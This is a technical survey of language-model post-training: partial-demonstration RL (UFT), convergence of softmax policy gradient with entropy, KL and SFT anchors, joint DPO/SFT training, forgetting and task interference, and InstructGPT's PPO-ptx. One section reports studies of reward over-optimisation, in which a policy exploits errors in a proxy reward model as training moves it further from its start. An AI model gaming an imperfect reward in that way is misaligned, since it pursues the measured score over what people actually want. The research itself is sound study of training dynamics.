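Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2025), in *UFT*, prove that partial demonstrations can keep the number of attempts needed in training from growing exponentially with solution length. They model problem solving as a tree in which a full solution takes H choices, each with B options, and only the final nodes, or leaves, carry a reward. They show that for any algorithm that learns from rewards alone, there is a tree with a single correct leaf on which the algorithm must try at least B^H/4 leaves before it can solve the problem half the time. For B = 2 and H = 20, that is at least 262,144 leaves.

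The proof hides the correct leaf at random, so a failed attempt rules out one leaf but gives no information about which of the others is correct. A pretrained model starts out better than this worst case because it already assigns sensible continuations higher probability. But its success rate still falls exponentially with H if it gets each step right with a fixed probability below 1.

Their method, unified fine-tuning (UFT), shows the model the first part of a worked solution as a hint and lets it finish. In the version that Liu and colleagues tested on language models, each update works as follows:

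1. The training program draws a batch of questions with worked solutions.
2. It sets the share of each solution to reveal. This share falls along a cosine curve from 0.95 to 0.05 over the first 300 of 500 updates, and is zero after that.
3. It draws a random hint length, with this share as the average, up to a maximum of five segments such as sentences.
4. It adds the hint to the question and samples four completions from the model.
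5. It takes a GRPO step on the objective below.

objective = reward for the completion − β × KL(π‖π_ref) on the completion + β × log π(hint)

The last term is an SFT anchor on the revealed part of the solution, where β, set to 0.001, serves as λ. This anchor disappears when the hints stop after 300 updates.

The theorem concerns a simplified algorithm. It gives every node its own logits, draws the hint length uniformly from 0 to H, and samples a completion for every possible continuation of every node it visits. At the end, it returns the best policy from the whole run. If β is small enough, this algorithm reaches a 50% success rate after exploring on the order of

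B × H⁵ × (log B)² / Δ²

leaves, where Δ is the difference in reward between a correct answer and the next best outcome. The number of steps H now appears as the base of a power instead of as an exponent.

Hints achieve this by breaking the search into short pieces. With 19 of the 20 steps revealed, the model has one choice left to guess and succeeds half the time. Once it has learned that choice, a hint of 18 steps again leaves only one uncertain choice. Because the algorithm draws hint lengths uniformly, it starts from each point on the correct path with probability 1/(H + 1).

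The exponential improvement comes from starting part of the way along a correct solution, not from the imitation term. In the proof, β appears only as a source of error, and the bound is tightest at β = 0. PrefixRL, the method in *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), uses demonstrations only as starting points. It runs RL from partial solutions and masks the gradient on the demonstrated part, so the model never trains to imitate it. *h1* (2025) uses a curriculum that starts with short chains of problems and lengthens them. In a simplified model, and under a condition on how fast gradients shrink, this also reduces the number of samples needed from exponential to polynomial in H.

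The guarantee is too loose to be informative for short tasks. With B = 2, H = 20, Δ = 0.9 and a uniform starting policy, the formal theorem's bound is about 4.5 trillion explored leaves, although the whole tree has only about a million. The bound drops below the B^H/4 lower bound only once H reaches about 50. The guarantee shows how the amount of exploration grows with H, but it doesn't estimate how many samples a real run needs.

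The theorem also compares an algorithm that has seen the correct path with one that has not. In the same 20-step tree, plain SFT on the demonstrated path would reach a 50% success rate in fewer than 20 updates, without sampling any responses. The theorem therefore shows no advantage for UFT over SFT, or over SFT followed by RL. Any advantage would have to come from performance on new questions, which the tree model does not cover.

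Liu and colleagues measured that performance on small Qwen and Llama models. They trained each model separately on number puzzles, school mathematics and logic puzzles, and averaged accuracy over nine test sets. R³ is an earlier method that uses hints of uniformly random length and no imitation term.

| Model | RL alone | SFT then RL | R³ | UFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 3.25% | 7.28% | 7.36% | 9.45% |
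| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 16.08% | 11.70% | 18.65% | 22.23% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.15% | 17.34% | 28.02% | 30.93% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.80% | 3.29% | 2.20% | 3.52% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.01% | 4.79% | 5.03% | 3.72% |

UFT performed best on three of the five models. Its large lead over SFT followed by RL on the two bigger Qwen models is partly due to poor demonstrations. SFT on the human-written solutions lowered the 3B model's accuracy from 17.13% to 15.25% and the 1.5B model's from 14.29% to 9.36%, so RL started from a weaker model.

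The imitation term seemed to matter in practice. On the smaller models, RL with UFT's hint schedule but no imitation term did worse than SFT followed by RL, and adding the term closed the gap. Liu and colleagues suggest that the term teaches the model things it did not learn in pretraining, whereas a single right-or-wrong signal per response carries little information.

### The trade-off between speed and bias

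Reward training is also slow near the end. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, study policies with a separate logit for every action and assume exact gradients. When the policy chooses among a fixed set of responses with one best option, the gap between its expected reward and the best reward after t updates is at most

1 / (c² × t),

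where c is the lowest probability that the best response has at any point in the run. They also prove that the gap eventually stays above a constant divided by t, so 1/t is the true rate.

The rate follows from how the gradient behaves near the optimum. The gradient shrinks in proportion to the remaining gap, and a small update closes the gap by an amount roughly proportional to the square of the gradient, so each update removes a smaller fraction of the gap than the last. In the two-response example, starting from equal probabilities, the probability of A reaches 0.99 after about 54 updates of size 1, 0.999 after about 500 and 0.9999 after about 5,000.

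The constant c can matter more than the rate. Mei and colleagues give an example with three responses, with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. From starting probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy is close to optimal within 100 updates. If the first two probabilities are swapped, the policy first moves towards the second-best response and takes more than 7,000 updates to move away from it.

Mei and colleagues add an entropy bonus, τ times the policy's entropy, to expected reward and prove that training then converges exponentially fast. Near the new optimum, the gradient is at least proportional to the square root of the remaining gap in the objective, so each update removes at least a fixed fraction of that gap. But the new optimum gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r/τ), so it always leaves some probability on worse responses. This distribution is the exponential tilt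 of the previous section with a uniform reference model.

The two-response example shows how closely the speed and the bias are linked:

| τ | Final probability of A | Reward lost | Updates to halve the remaining distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | about 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.119 | about 6 |
| 0.2 | 0.9933 | 0.0067 | about 260 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | about 76,000 |

A strong bonus makes training converge quickly, but to a poor policy. Weakening the bonus brings the final policy close to optimal, but makes the exponential convergence too slow to be of much use.

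The faster rate also describes progress towards the regularised optimum rather than progress in reward. Without the bonus, reward training takes only about 80 updates to raise A's probability from 0.5 to 0.9933, which is where training with the bonus ends when τ = 0.2. In this example, the bonus speeds A's rise only while A is less likely than B, and slows it after that. It helps increase reward by moving the policy away from bad responses on which it has already concentrated.

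Mei and colleagues consider two ways to remove the bias. The first is to train with the bonus until the best response is also the most likely, then turn the bonus off. The remaining gap then shrinks at the 1/t rate, but with a constant that no longer depends on a bad starting point. The first phase can be long, since its proven length grows like exp(1/τ). Its exact length depends on the gap between the best and second-best rewards, which developers usually don't know. The second is to lower τ gradually, in proportion to 1/log t. They have only a partial result for this method, because the proof of fast convergence needs every response to keep some minimum probability, and removing the bias means letting the probabilities of the worse responses go to zero.

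### What carries over to KL and SFT anchors

The results for a fixed set of responses carry over directly to a KL anchor. Expanding the penalty gives

expected reward − β × KL(π‖π_ref) = average of (r + β log π_ref) + β × entropy of π,

which is the entropy-regularised objective with an adjusted reward. As long as the reference model gives every response some probability, the same argument gives exponential convergence to the KL-anchored optimum. This does not make a KL anchor a remedy for sparse reward. If the reference model gives A a probability of one in a million, the anchor pulls A back towards that figure, and A can reach 0.5 only if β is below about 0.072.

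The theorem that comes closest to covering an SFT anchor is in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, which studies expected reward plus λ times the average of log π over all states and actions. The added term, called a log barrier, has the form of an SFT anchor whose demonstrations include every action in every state equally often. According to *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023), plain softmax policy gradient can take exponential time or worse to make real progress, while the log-barrier version needs a number of updates that is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions.

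For language models, this is only an analogy. Each possible partial response is a separate state, so the number of states grows exponentially with response length. Real demonstrations also cover only a few paths through those states, whereas the log barrier covers them all.

The early speed-up does carry over, provided the demonstrations contain good responses. If the demonstration is A, the gradient on A's logit in the two-response example is

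π(A) × (1 − π(A)) + λ × (1 − π(A)).

Only the second term, which comes from SFT, survives when A is rare. With A starting at one in a million, the methods compare as follows:

| Objective | Updates until A reaches 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Reward alone | about 500,000 |
| Reward + 0.2 × entropy | about 140,000 |
| Reward + 0.1 × SFT term | about 60 |
| SFT alone | 8 |

This is consistent with the failure of entropy bonuses on NarrativeQA. An entropy bonus raises the probability of every unlikely response, and in a language model almost all of those are useless. Training on a demonstration instead raises the probability of a specific useful response.

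The exponential rate at the end of training carries over only when the SFT anchor also biases the final policy. If every demonstration is A, the anchored optimum gives A probability 1, and convergence near it still follows the slow 1/t rate. If some demonstrations are B, the optimum keeps some probability on B and convergence becomes exponential, but the policy gives up some reward.

At the optimum under an SFT anchor, this bias leaves the policy's expected reward at most λ below the best possible reward, because the constant ν equals λ plus the policy's expected reward and no response can earn more than ν. Lowering λ to zero removes the bias, provided training keeps up with the optimum as it moves.

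The timing of the reduction in λ matters because only the reward gradient remains once λ is close to zero. Suppose training starts with λ = 0.1 and later drops the SFT term. If the term is dropped after 60 updates, A has a probability of about 0.5, and reward alone can raise it to 0.99 in about 54 more updates. If it is dropped after 30, A has a probability of only about 0.0004, and reward alone needs about 1,250 more updates to raise it to 0.5. The schedule should therefore depend on how often the model succeeds as well as on the number of updates.

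An SFT weight that starts high and falls to zero is a gradual version of SFT followed by RL. These results support using imitation early in training, but they do not show that a gradual change works better than a sudden one. They also assume that reward is the only goal, so they don't account for any merits of the demonstrations that the reward doesn't measure.

### Joint and sequential training with two losses

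Some developers want a model that does well on both losses at the end, for instance one that follows human preferences and also keeps the skills it learned from demonstrations. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, study this case with DPO as the preference method. They minimise

λ × DPO loss + (1 − λ) × SFT loss.

Here λ multiplies the preference loss, so a larger λ means less imitation, the reverse of its role above. The two losses can use different datasets. Fernando and colleagues argue that the KL anchor inside DPO cannot prevent forgetting in that case, because it holds the model near its reference only on the preference prompts, not on the SFT prompts.

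#### The lower bound for sequential training

Their first theorem concerns DPO followed by SFT, with the same number of updates in each phase. For some datasets, the weighted loss stays above its minimum by at least a constant, however long both phases run. The theorem assumes a log-linear model, in which each response has a fixed list of features and its probability is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of them.

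The proof uses a model with a single parameter θ, trained on one preference pair and one demonstration chosen so that the two losses conflict. The DPO loss falls as θ decreases, and the SFT loss falls as θ increases. With equal weights, the weighted loss is lowest at θ = −5. A long DPO phase pushes θ below −10, and an equally long SFT phase then raises it above 0, where the weighted loss is at least about 0.26 above its minimum.

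θ passes through −5 on its way from −10 to 0, so a developer who stopped the SFT phase at the right moment would get exactly the best compromise. The theorem therefore counts against running both phases for a long, equal time, but not against every sequential schedule. In a model with many parameters, the second phase may miss the best compromise, so early stopping would not always work this well. The constructed example also doesn't show how often real datasets conflict this sharply. Fernando and colleagues compared their own two datasets and found some signs of inconsistent labels, which they describe as less conclusive than the constructed example.

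#### ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT

Summing the two losses takes more memory and time than sequential training because each update involves processing both kinds of data. Fernando and colleagues propose two methods that use only one of the losses in each update.

ALRIGHT chooses the loss at random. At each update, it does the following:

1. It picks DPO with probability λ and SFT with probability 1 − λ.
2. It samples a preference pair or a demonstration to match.
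3. It takes one gradient step on that loss.

On average, this step equals a step on the weighted sum. After T updates with a step size proportional to 1/√T, the expected gap between the weighted loss and its minimum is at most a constant times log T/√T. Increasing T from 10,000 to a million reduces this bound by a factor of less than seven, because log T/√T falls from 0.092 to 0.014.

MAXRIGHT chooses the loss that lags most:

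1. It measures both losses on fresh samples.
2. It subtracts from each the lowest value that the loss reached in a separate run devoted to it alone.
3. It multiplies the DPO gap by λ and the SFT gap by 1 − λ.
4. It takes one gradient step on the loss with the larger result.

If the DPO loss is 0.2 above its best value and the SFT loss is 0.3 above, then at λ = 0.5 the weighted gaps are 0.10 and 0.15, so MAXRIGHT takes an SFT step. The method is meant to reduce the larger of the two gaps instead of their sum, so it can settle on a different compromise from ALRIGHT. MAXRIGHT has no convergence theorem of its own. To save computation, Fernando and colleagues measured both losses only every ten updates in their main experiments and used the latest known values in between. With an interval of 1,000 updates, the model swung back and forth between the two losses.

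The log T/√T guarantee requires both losses to be convex, meaning that any local minimum is also a global minimum. This holds for a log-linear model but not for a full neural network. The guarantee also applies to the weighted loss, not to reward. A policy can have a low DPO loss without producing better responses, and the policy that earns the most reward may be far from the best compromise between the two losses. The theorem also does not cover RL on the model's own samples, which has to find good responses by chance, whereas DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs.

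#### Tests on Pythia-1B and Llama-3-8B

Fernando and colleagues tested the methods on human preference data and demonstrations written by GPT-4. On Pythia-1B, running DPO first and SFT second left the model strongly biased towards the SFT loss, even when DPO made five times as many passes over its data as SFT. Running SFT first gave a better DPO loss and a worse SFT loss. MAXRIGHT came closest to the best values of both losses in the runs with DPO first. Summing the losses gave results similar to alternating between them but took over 50% longer than sequential training.

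On Llama-3-8B, sequential training ran SFT first and DPO second. Fernando and colleagues measured general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They also asked GPT-4-Turbo to compare each model's answers with the human-preferred answers in the preference dataset. With equal weight on the two losses, the results were:

| Method | Win rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 65.6% | 72.8% |
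| Summed loss | 84.2% | 73.4% |
| ALRIGHT | 85.8% | 72.7% |
| MAXRIGHT | 86.1% | 73.4% |

At the two other weightings tested, the three joint methods also had win rates above 80%, while sequential training stayed below 60%. Training on the summed loss took up to 58% longer than sequential training, but the alternating methods added little time.

The gap in win rate is large, but it does not measure success on the preference loss. Sequential training finished with DPO, and on Pythia-1B that order gave a better DPO loss than joint training. The gap more likely reflects style. The demonstrations came from GPT-4 and the judge was GPT-4-Turbo, so a model that kept the demonstrations' detailed style had an advantage. When asked what goes in a tackle box, the sequential model gave a short, joking reply, whereas the joint models listed the contents. This difference supports the claim that the second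 phase made the model forget the first, but it is weaker evidence of which model people would prefer.

The runs also differed in when they stopped. Fernando and colleagues ended joint training once it reached a target trade-off, taken from an earlier ALRIGHT run, but gave sequential training no stopping rule. In their constructed example, stopping the second phase in time would have eliminated the gap. A fairer test would tune the length of each phase as carefully as the mixing weight, as some later comparisons on reasoning tasks try to do.

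## Experiments that measure how far training moves a model

Theory predicts the direction in which reward training moves a policy, but researchers have to measure how far a real model moves. They usually measure the KL divergence between the trained model and the model it started from, then check whether the model has lost true reward, old skills or variety in its outputs.

### Reward over-optimisation

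When the reward comes from a model fitted to people's judgments, training maximises an imperfect proxy for what people want. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a policy can follow such a proxy before true quality falls. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true, or "gold", reward. The experiment had four steps:

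1. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with the one it scored higher.
2. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels.
3. They optimised a GPT-3 policy, already fine-tuned on human demonstrations, against a proxy.
4. They scored the resulting responses with the gold model.

The third step used either PPO or best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n changes the distribution of outputs without changing any parameters. The new distribution's KL divergence from the initial policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

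With d as the square root of KL(π‖π_init), the gain in gold reward followed these formulas:

best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

α and β are fitted constants that differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy, so β is not the weight of a KL penalty. Both curves rise and then fall. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for RL. Best-of-n loses its whole gain when the KL reaches four times its value at the peak, and RL does so at about 7.4 times the KL at its own peak.

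Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying different functional forms, and the RL formula cannot hold near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. However, they chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Gao and colleagues also varied the weight of the KL penalty in PPO. At any given distance from the initial policy, runs with and without a penalty had about the same gold reward. The penalty only made the policy settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping the run early would have done, so it prevented the decline in gold reward without raising the peak. The researchers warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and PPO's clipping was already slowing the policy's movement in every run. If the result holds more widely, developers who use a KL anchor against over-optimisation still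 need to know roughly where gold reward peaks, because the right penalty weight depends on it.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the RL formula to DPO and similar methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold reward. The fit has half the error of a quadratic in KL. These methods therefore over-optimise even without a separate reward model.

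Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of preference data, which Gao and colleagues had varied without finding a clean law. They assume that the true rewards of possible responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If K is the allowed KL divergence from the base policy and M the number of comparisons, the gain in true reward is at most

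σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. A gain of two standard deviations therefore needs at least 2 nats of movement, even with a perfect reward. The bound also implies that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Beyond that point, further movement cannot raise the bound and risks exploiting errors in the proxy.

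Aouad and colleagues tested how peak gold reward depends on the amount of data, M, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. With noise-free labels, a straight line in √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward as M rose from 600 to 300,000. That 500-fold increase raises √(log M) by only about 40%. For the smallest proxy, a line in log M fitted almost equally well, so the exact shape of the growth is less certain than its slowness. The experiments selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model and trained no policy, so they do not retest the finding about KL penalties in PPO.

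### Forgetting and distance from the base model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that RL without a KL penalty damaged old skills less than SFT did. The opposite would be expected if distance from the starting model were harmful in itself. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can. The RL runs used GRPO with a reward for success. For the language models, they measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge, common sense and programming.

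Both RL and SFT can trade old skills for new ones, so Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings, rather than one per method, and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach. As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on the old benchmarks stayed nearly unchanged with RL but fell substantially with SFT. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from SFT came with a sharp drop in the old benchmark scores.

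Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in larger models. Their main comparison used correct responses from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as the SFT demonstrations. The table gives the gain on the target task and the average drop on other tasks, in percentage points. A negative drop is a small improvement.

| Model and target task | SFT gain | SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
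| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instruction following | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

The KL penalty does not explain the difference. When Chen and colleagues removed it from GRPO, the balance between gain and drop stayed about the same, except for Llama models trained on instruction following.

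#### KL on the new task as a predictor

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under both supervised fine-tuning and RL. The best predictor they found was KL(π₀‖π), measured on prompts from the new task, where π₀ is the base model and π is the trained model. The usual RL penalty takes the divergence in the other direction, KL(π‖π₀).

The most detailed experiment used a small network that classified handwritten digits as odd or even. The network could name any even digit for an even image, so many different policies were fully correct. Forgetting meant the loss of accuracy on pictures of clothing, which the network had also learned to classify. Across SFT and RL runs, a quadratic curve in KL(π₀‖π) explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The usual direction, KL(π‖π₀), explained 93%, so this experiment gives little reason to prefer one direction over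 the other. The size of the weight change explained only 34% to 58%, depending on the measure.

Shenfeld and colleagues also used this network to test the explanation directly. They calculated which correct labels lay closest to the base model's predictions and ran SFT on those, which caused less forgetting than RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model matched RL's trade-off. RL's advantage therefore came from the distribution it learned, and SFT could gain the same advantage from suitable data.

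In the language models, the same kind of curve explained 71% of the variation, and Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the rest to noisy estimates. Chen and colleagues report that the link between KL and forgetting does not always hold in their runs. KL on the new task is a useful warning sign of forgetting, but a developer who cares about particular old skills still has to test them.

#### Why training on the model's own responses helps

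Unlike SFT, RL trains on the model's own responses (on-policy data) and lowers the probability of wrong ones. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these differences separately on the chemistry task and found that only the on-policy data mattered. A simple policy-gradient method that rewarded correct responses and ignored wrong ones behaved much like GRPO. SimPO, a preference method that lowered the probability of wrong responses from another model, behaved much like SFT.

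They also prove that, under certain conditions and with a pass-or-fail reward, policy gradient converges to the fully correct policy with the smallest KL(π‖π₀). Suppose the base model gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and both B and C are correct. The closest fully correct policy drops A and keeps B and C in their original ratio, at 0.6 and 0.4, which puts it 0.69 nats from the base model. If all the demonstrations are C, SFT ends 1.61 nats away.

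The theorem assumes an idealised update that completely reweights the model's responses. An ordinary gradient step on the logits changes the ratio of B's probability to C's, because each response's gradient is proportional to its current probability. At the start, the gradient is 0.15 for B and 0.10 for C, so B gains on C although both are correct. Real RL can therefore move the model further than the theorem implies.

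How much a model forgets during SFT depends on which model wrote the demonstrations. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained two models on demonstrations from Qwen3-32B. Gemma-3-12B forgot across a much broader range of tasks than Qwen3-14B, which belongs to the same family as Qwen3-32B. The SFT-trained Qwen model even beat the RL models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions outside the training tasks. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) offers a possible reason. It proves for a simple linear classifier that correct demonstrations can still disturb earlier predictions if training also fits their style.

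### Interference between tasks

Developers often train one model on several tasks in sequence, and each stage can undo what the model learned in the one before. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with training on all the tasks together. They trained a distilled Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics, science, logic and programming, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters.

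| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 83.1% | 34.9% | 31.0% | 15.0% |
| SFT in stages | 78.2% | 31.1% | 9.0% | 14.3% |
| SFT on mixed data | 84.6% | 38.9% | 34.0% | 16.0% |
| RL in stages | 86.6% | 49.3% | 43.0% | 17.3% |
| RL on mixed data | 85.2% | 43.2% | 37.0% | 15.7% |

Zhu and colleagues summarise the staged runs as a 23.1% decline under SFT and a 24.9% gain under RL. These are averages of relative changes, and the decline comes mostly from logic, where accuracy fell by 22 points. When the data was mixed, SFT produced gains on all four tasks, so most of the earlier losses came from training on one task at a time.

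They trace the difference to the updates. SFT changed the parameters about 250 times as much as RL did, and RL's changes for different tasks were almost perpendicular to each other. They attribute this partly to GRPO's advantages summing to zero within a group, which cancels any gradient component shared by all the responses. SFT follows that component in full. They also note that RL changed few parameters by more than a tiny amount. Shenfeld and colleagues saw the same sparsity, but found that in their runs it came from a 16-bit number format that rounded small changes away. With 32-bit numbers, the sparsity disappeared and the models performed identically to the 16-bit ones.

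Perpendicular updates do not guarantee that training on one task will preserve performance on another. In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Thinking on programming, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, in that order. The mathematics score reached 66.49 after the mathematics stage, then fell to 59.90 after question answering and 57.66 after creative writing. When they trained on all the domains jointly, the gradients for mathematics and question answering stayed close to perpendicular.

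The gradient describes only the first-order effect of an update. If δ is the change a later task makes to the parameters, the loss on the earlier task changes by roughly

gradient · δ + ½ × δᵀHδ,

where H, the matrix of second derivatives, describes how sharply the loss curves. After training on mathematics has converged, the gradient for that task is small, so the second term can dominate. Ding and colleagues found that curvature along the parts of the update they had identified as harmful was four to seven times that along comparable random directions. A small step there can do a lot of damage. A short return to mathematics training raised the score from 57.66 to 66.04 with limited changes elsewhere, so the skill was easy to restore.

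The two results differ in model, tasks and training method, and no experiment has isolated which of these matters. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) also found substantial interference in RL on mathematics, chat and instruction following, whether the model was trained on the tasks in sequence or together. RL appears to interfere less than SFT on average, but it can still damage individual skills.

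Merging separately trained models is another way to measure conflict. In *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B on five tasks and combined the parameters of two copies at a time. With a merging method called TIES, the instruction-following score fell from 63.9 to 47.5 for SFT and stayed at 90.0 for GRPO. On logic puzzles, the score fell from 86.2 to 35.8 for SFT and from 85.2 to 64.6 for GRPO. They also found that mathematics training moved the parameters a distance of 6.5 with ordinary SFT, 2.36 with SFT on the model's own correct responses and 0.78 with RL.

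### Loss of variety

A model can keep its old skills and still produce a narrower range of answers. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured the range of answers in Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a checkpoint after each training stage. They sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks and calculated how much the responses differed in meaning. The table gives each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

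| Version of Olmo 3 7B | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (RL only) | none | none | −7 | 93% |

SFT caused the largest loss in both versions that used it. The Think version learned from the reasoning of only two teacher models, which Karouzos and colleagues consider the likely cause of its loss. The Instruct version used more varied data, but its SFT began from the Think model after SFT, so comparing the two versions does not isolate the effect of the data.

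Although RL had a small average effect on diversity, the Instruct version's RL stage removed 37% of the base model's diversity on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. RL-Zero kept its diversity on this task partly because it had changed so little. Its variants solved 49% to 61% of the problems on a single attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think.

Some loss of variety comes from removing errors. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct responses, 38% of the loss remained on MBPP, a set of programming problems, and 83% remained on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. Most of the narrowing on IFEval therefore affected correct responses.

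Narrowing can also stall RL training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide, describes a run in which the policy's entropy fell until the responses in each group looked alike and earned similar rewards, so the model stopped improving. Drift does not always reduce entropy. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) found that random rewards on a broad range of prompts raised entropy and made the models less capable.

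### Three meanings of drift

In the theory of Niu and colleagues, RL moves a model away from its data, whereas *RL's Razor* finds that RL keeps a model close to the base model. These results are compatible because they concern different distances. Drift can mean distance from the demonstrations, distance from the base model on the new task, or change in behaviour on old tasks.

In the example where B and C are both correct and every demonstration is C, the first two distances rank the methods in opposite orders:

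| Policy | Distance from the demonstrations, KL(data‖π) | Distance from the base model, KL(π‖π₀) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model (A 0.5, B 0.3, C 0.2) | 1.61 | 0 |
| Closest fully correct policy (B 0.6, C 0.4) | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| SFT (C 1.0) | 0 | 1.61 |

With an SFT anchor on these demonstrations, the optimum gives C probability 1 for any λ above zero, because B and C earn the same reward and only the SFT term favors one over the other. The result is therefore not a compromise between the last two rows. An anchor made from another model's outputs can cause drift from the base model even at a small weight, though the drift may take a long time. If the demonstrations were instead the base model's own correct responses, 60% B and 40% C, the anchored optimum would be the fully correct policy closest to the base model.

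SFT on responses from the initial model still causes more forgetting than RL, so using the model's own responses is less effective in practice than this calculation implies. When Chen and colleagues generated new responses at the start of each pass over the data, the forgetting became mild or disappeared, and accuracy on the target task matched or exceeded that of ordinary SFT. Anchor data may therefore need to be refreshed as the model changes.

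The table gives no information about old tasks, because their prompts are different. In a neural network, all prompts share the same parameters, so training on one task can change the responses to another. Demonstrations from the old tasks control this effect directly, as when mixed data prevented the losses from staged SFT, while an anchor on new-task demonstrations controls it only indirectly. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) derives the size of the effect for a model that divides its probability between old and new behaviour. SFT on new data alone eventually removes the old behaviour, but if a share λ of the training examples comes from the old tasks, the best policy keeps exactly a share λ of its probability on the old behaviour.

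## Experiments that add an imitation loss to training on human preferences

Training on old data can also protect old abilities when the reward comes from human judgments. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an early large test at OpenAI, which turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the rankings. The model predicted the preferences of contractors whose rankings were not in its training data with 69.6% accuracy. A policy can exploit the errors in such a reward, so an imitation term could both protect old abilities and guard against a mistaken reward.

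### PPO-ptx: pretraining text as an anchor

InstructGPT's training started with SFT on human demonstrations and continued with PPO. In the variant called PPO-ptx, the second stage maximised

average of [r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_SFT(y|x))] over the policy's own responses + γ × average of log π(z) over pretraining documents z,

with β = 0.02 and γ = 27.8. The bracket holds the reward and a KL anchor to the SFT model. The last term rewards the policy for predicting ordinary text, and γ plays the role of λ. For each response that the policy generated, the training program also drew eight examples from GPT-3's pretraining data, and each update added the two gradients together. Plain PPO is the same objective with γ = 0.

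Plain PPO made the model worse at several standard language tasks. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when prompted with a few worked examples.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2, reading comprehension (F1) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reasoning over paragraphs (F1) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| QuAC, questions in a dialogue (F1) | 45.4 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
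| French to English translation (BLEU) | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, common sense (accuracy) | 79.1% | 75.9% | 82.0% |

The pretraining term reversed most of these declines. It helped less on DROP without worked examples, where GPT-3 scored 27.5, PPO 13.1 and PPO-ptx 15.2. A model trained only with SFT scored 15.8, which suggests that most of the decline on DROP came from imitating demonstrations rather than from RL.

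Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether a stronger KL anchor could replace the pretraining term. Using the 1.3-billion-parameter model, they removed that term, made GPT-3 the reference model and raised β as far as 2.0, which is 100 times its usual value. Scores on DROP and SQuAD never fully recovered, and the reward fell sharply. With the pretraining term, a γ of 20 or more restored both scores, and a suitable γ reduced the reward only slightly.

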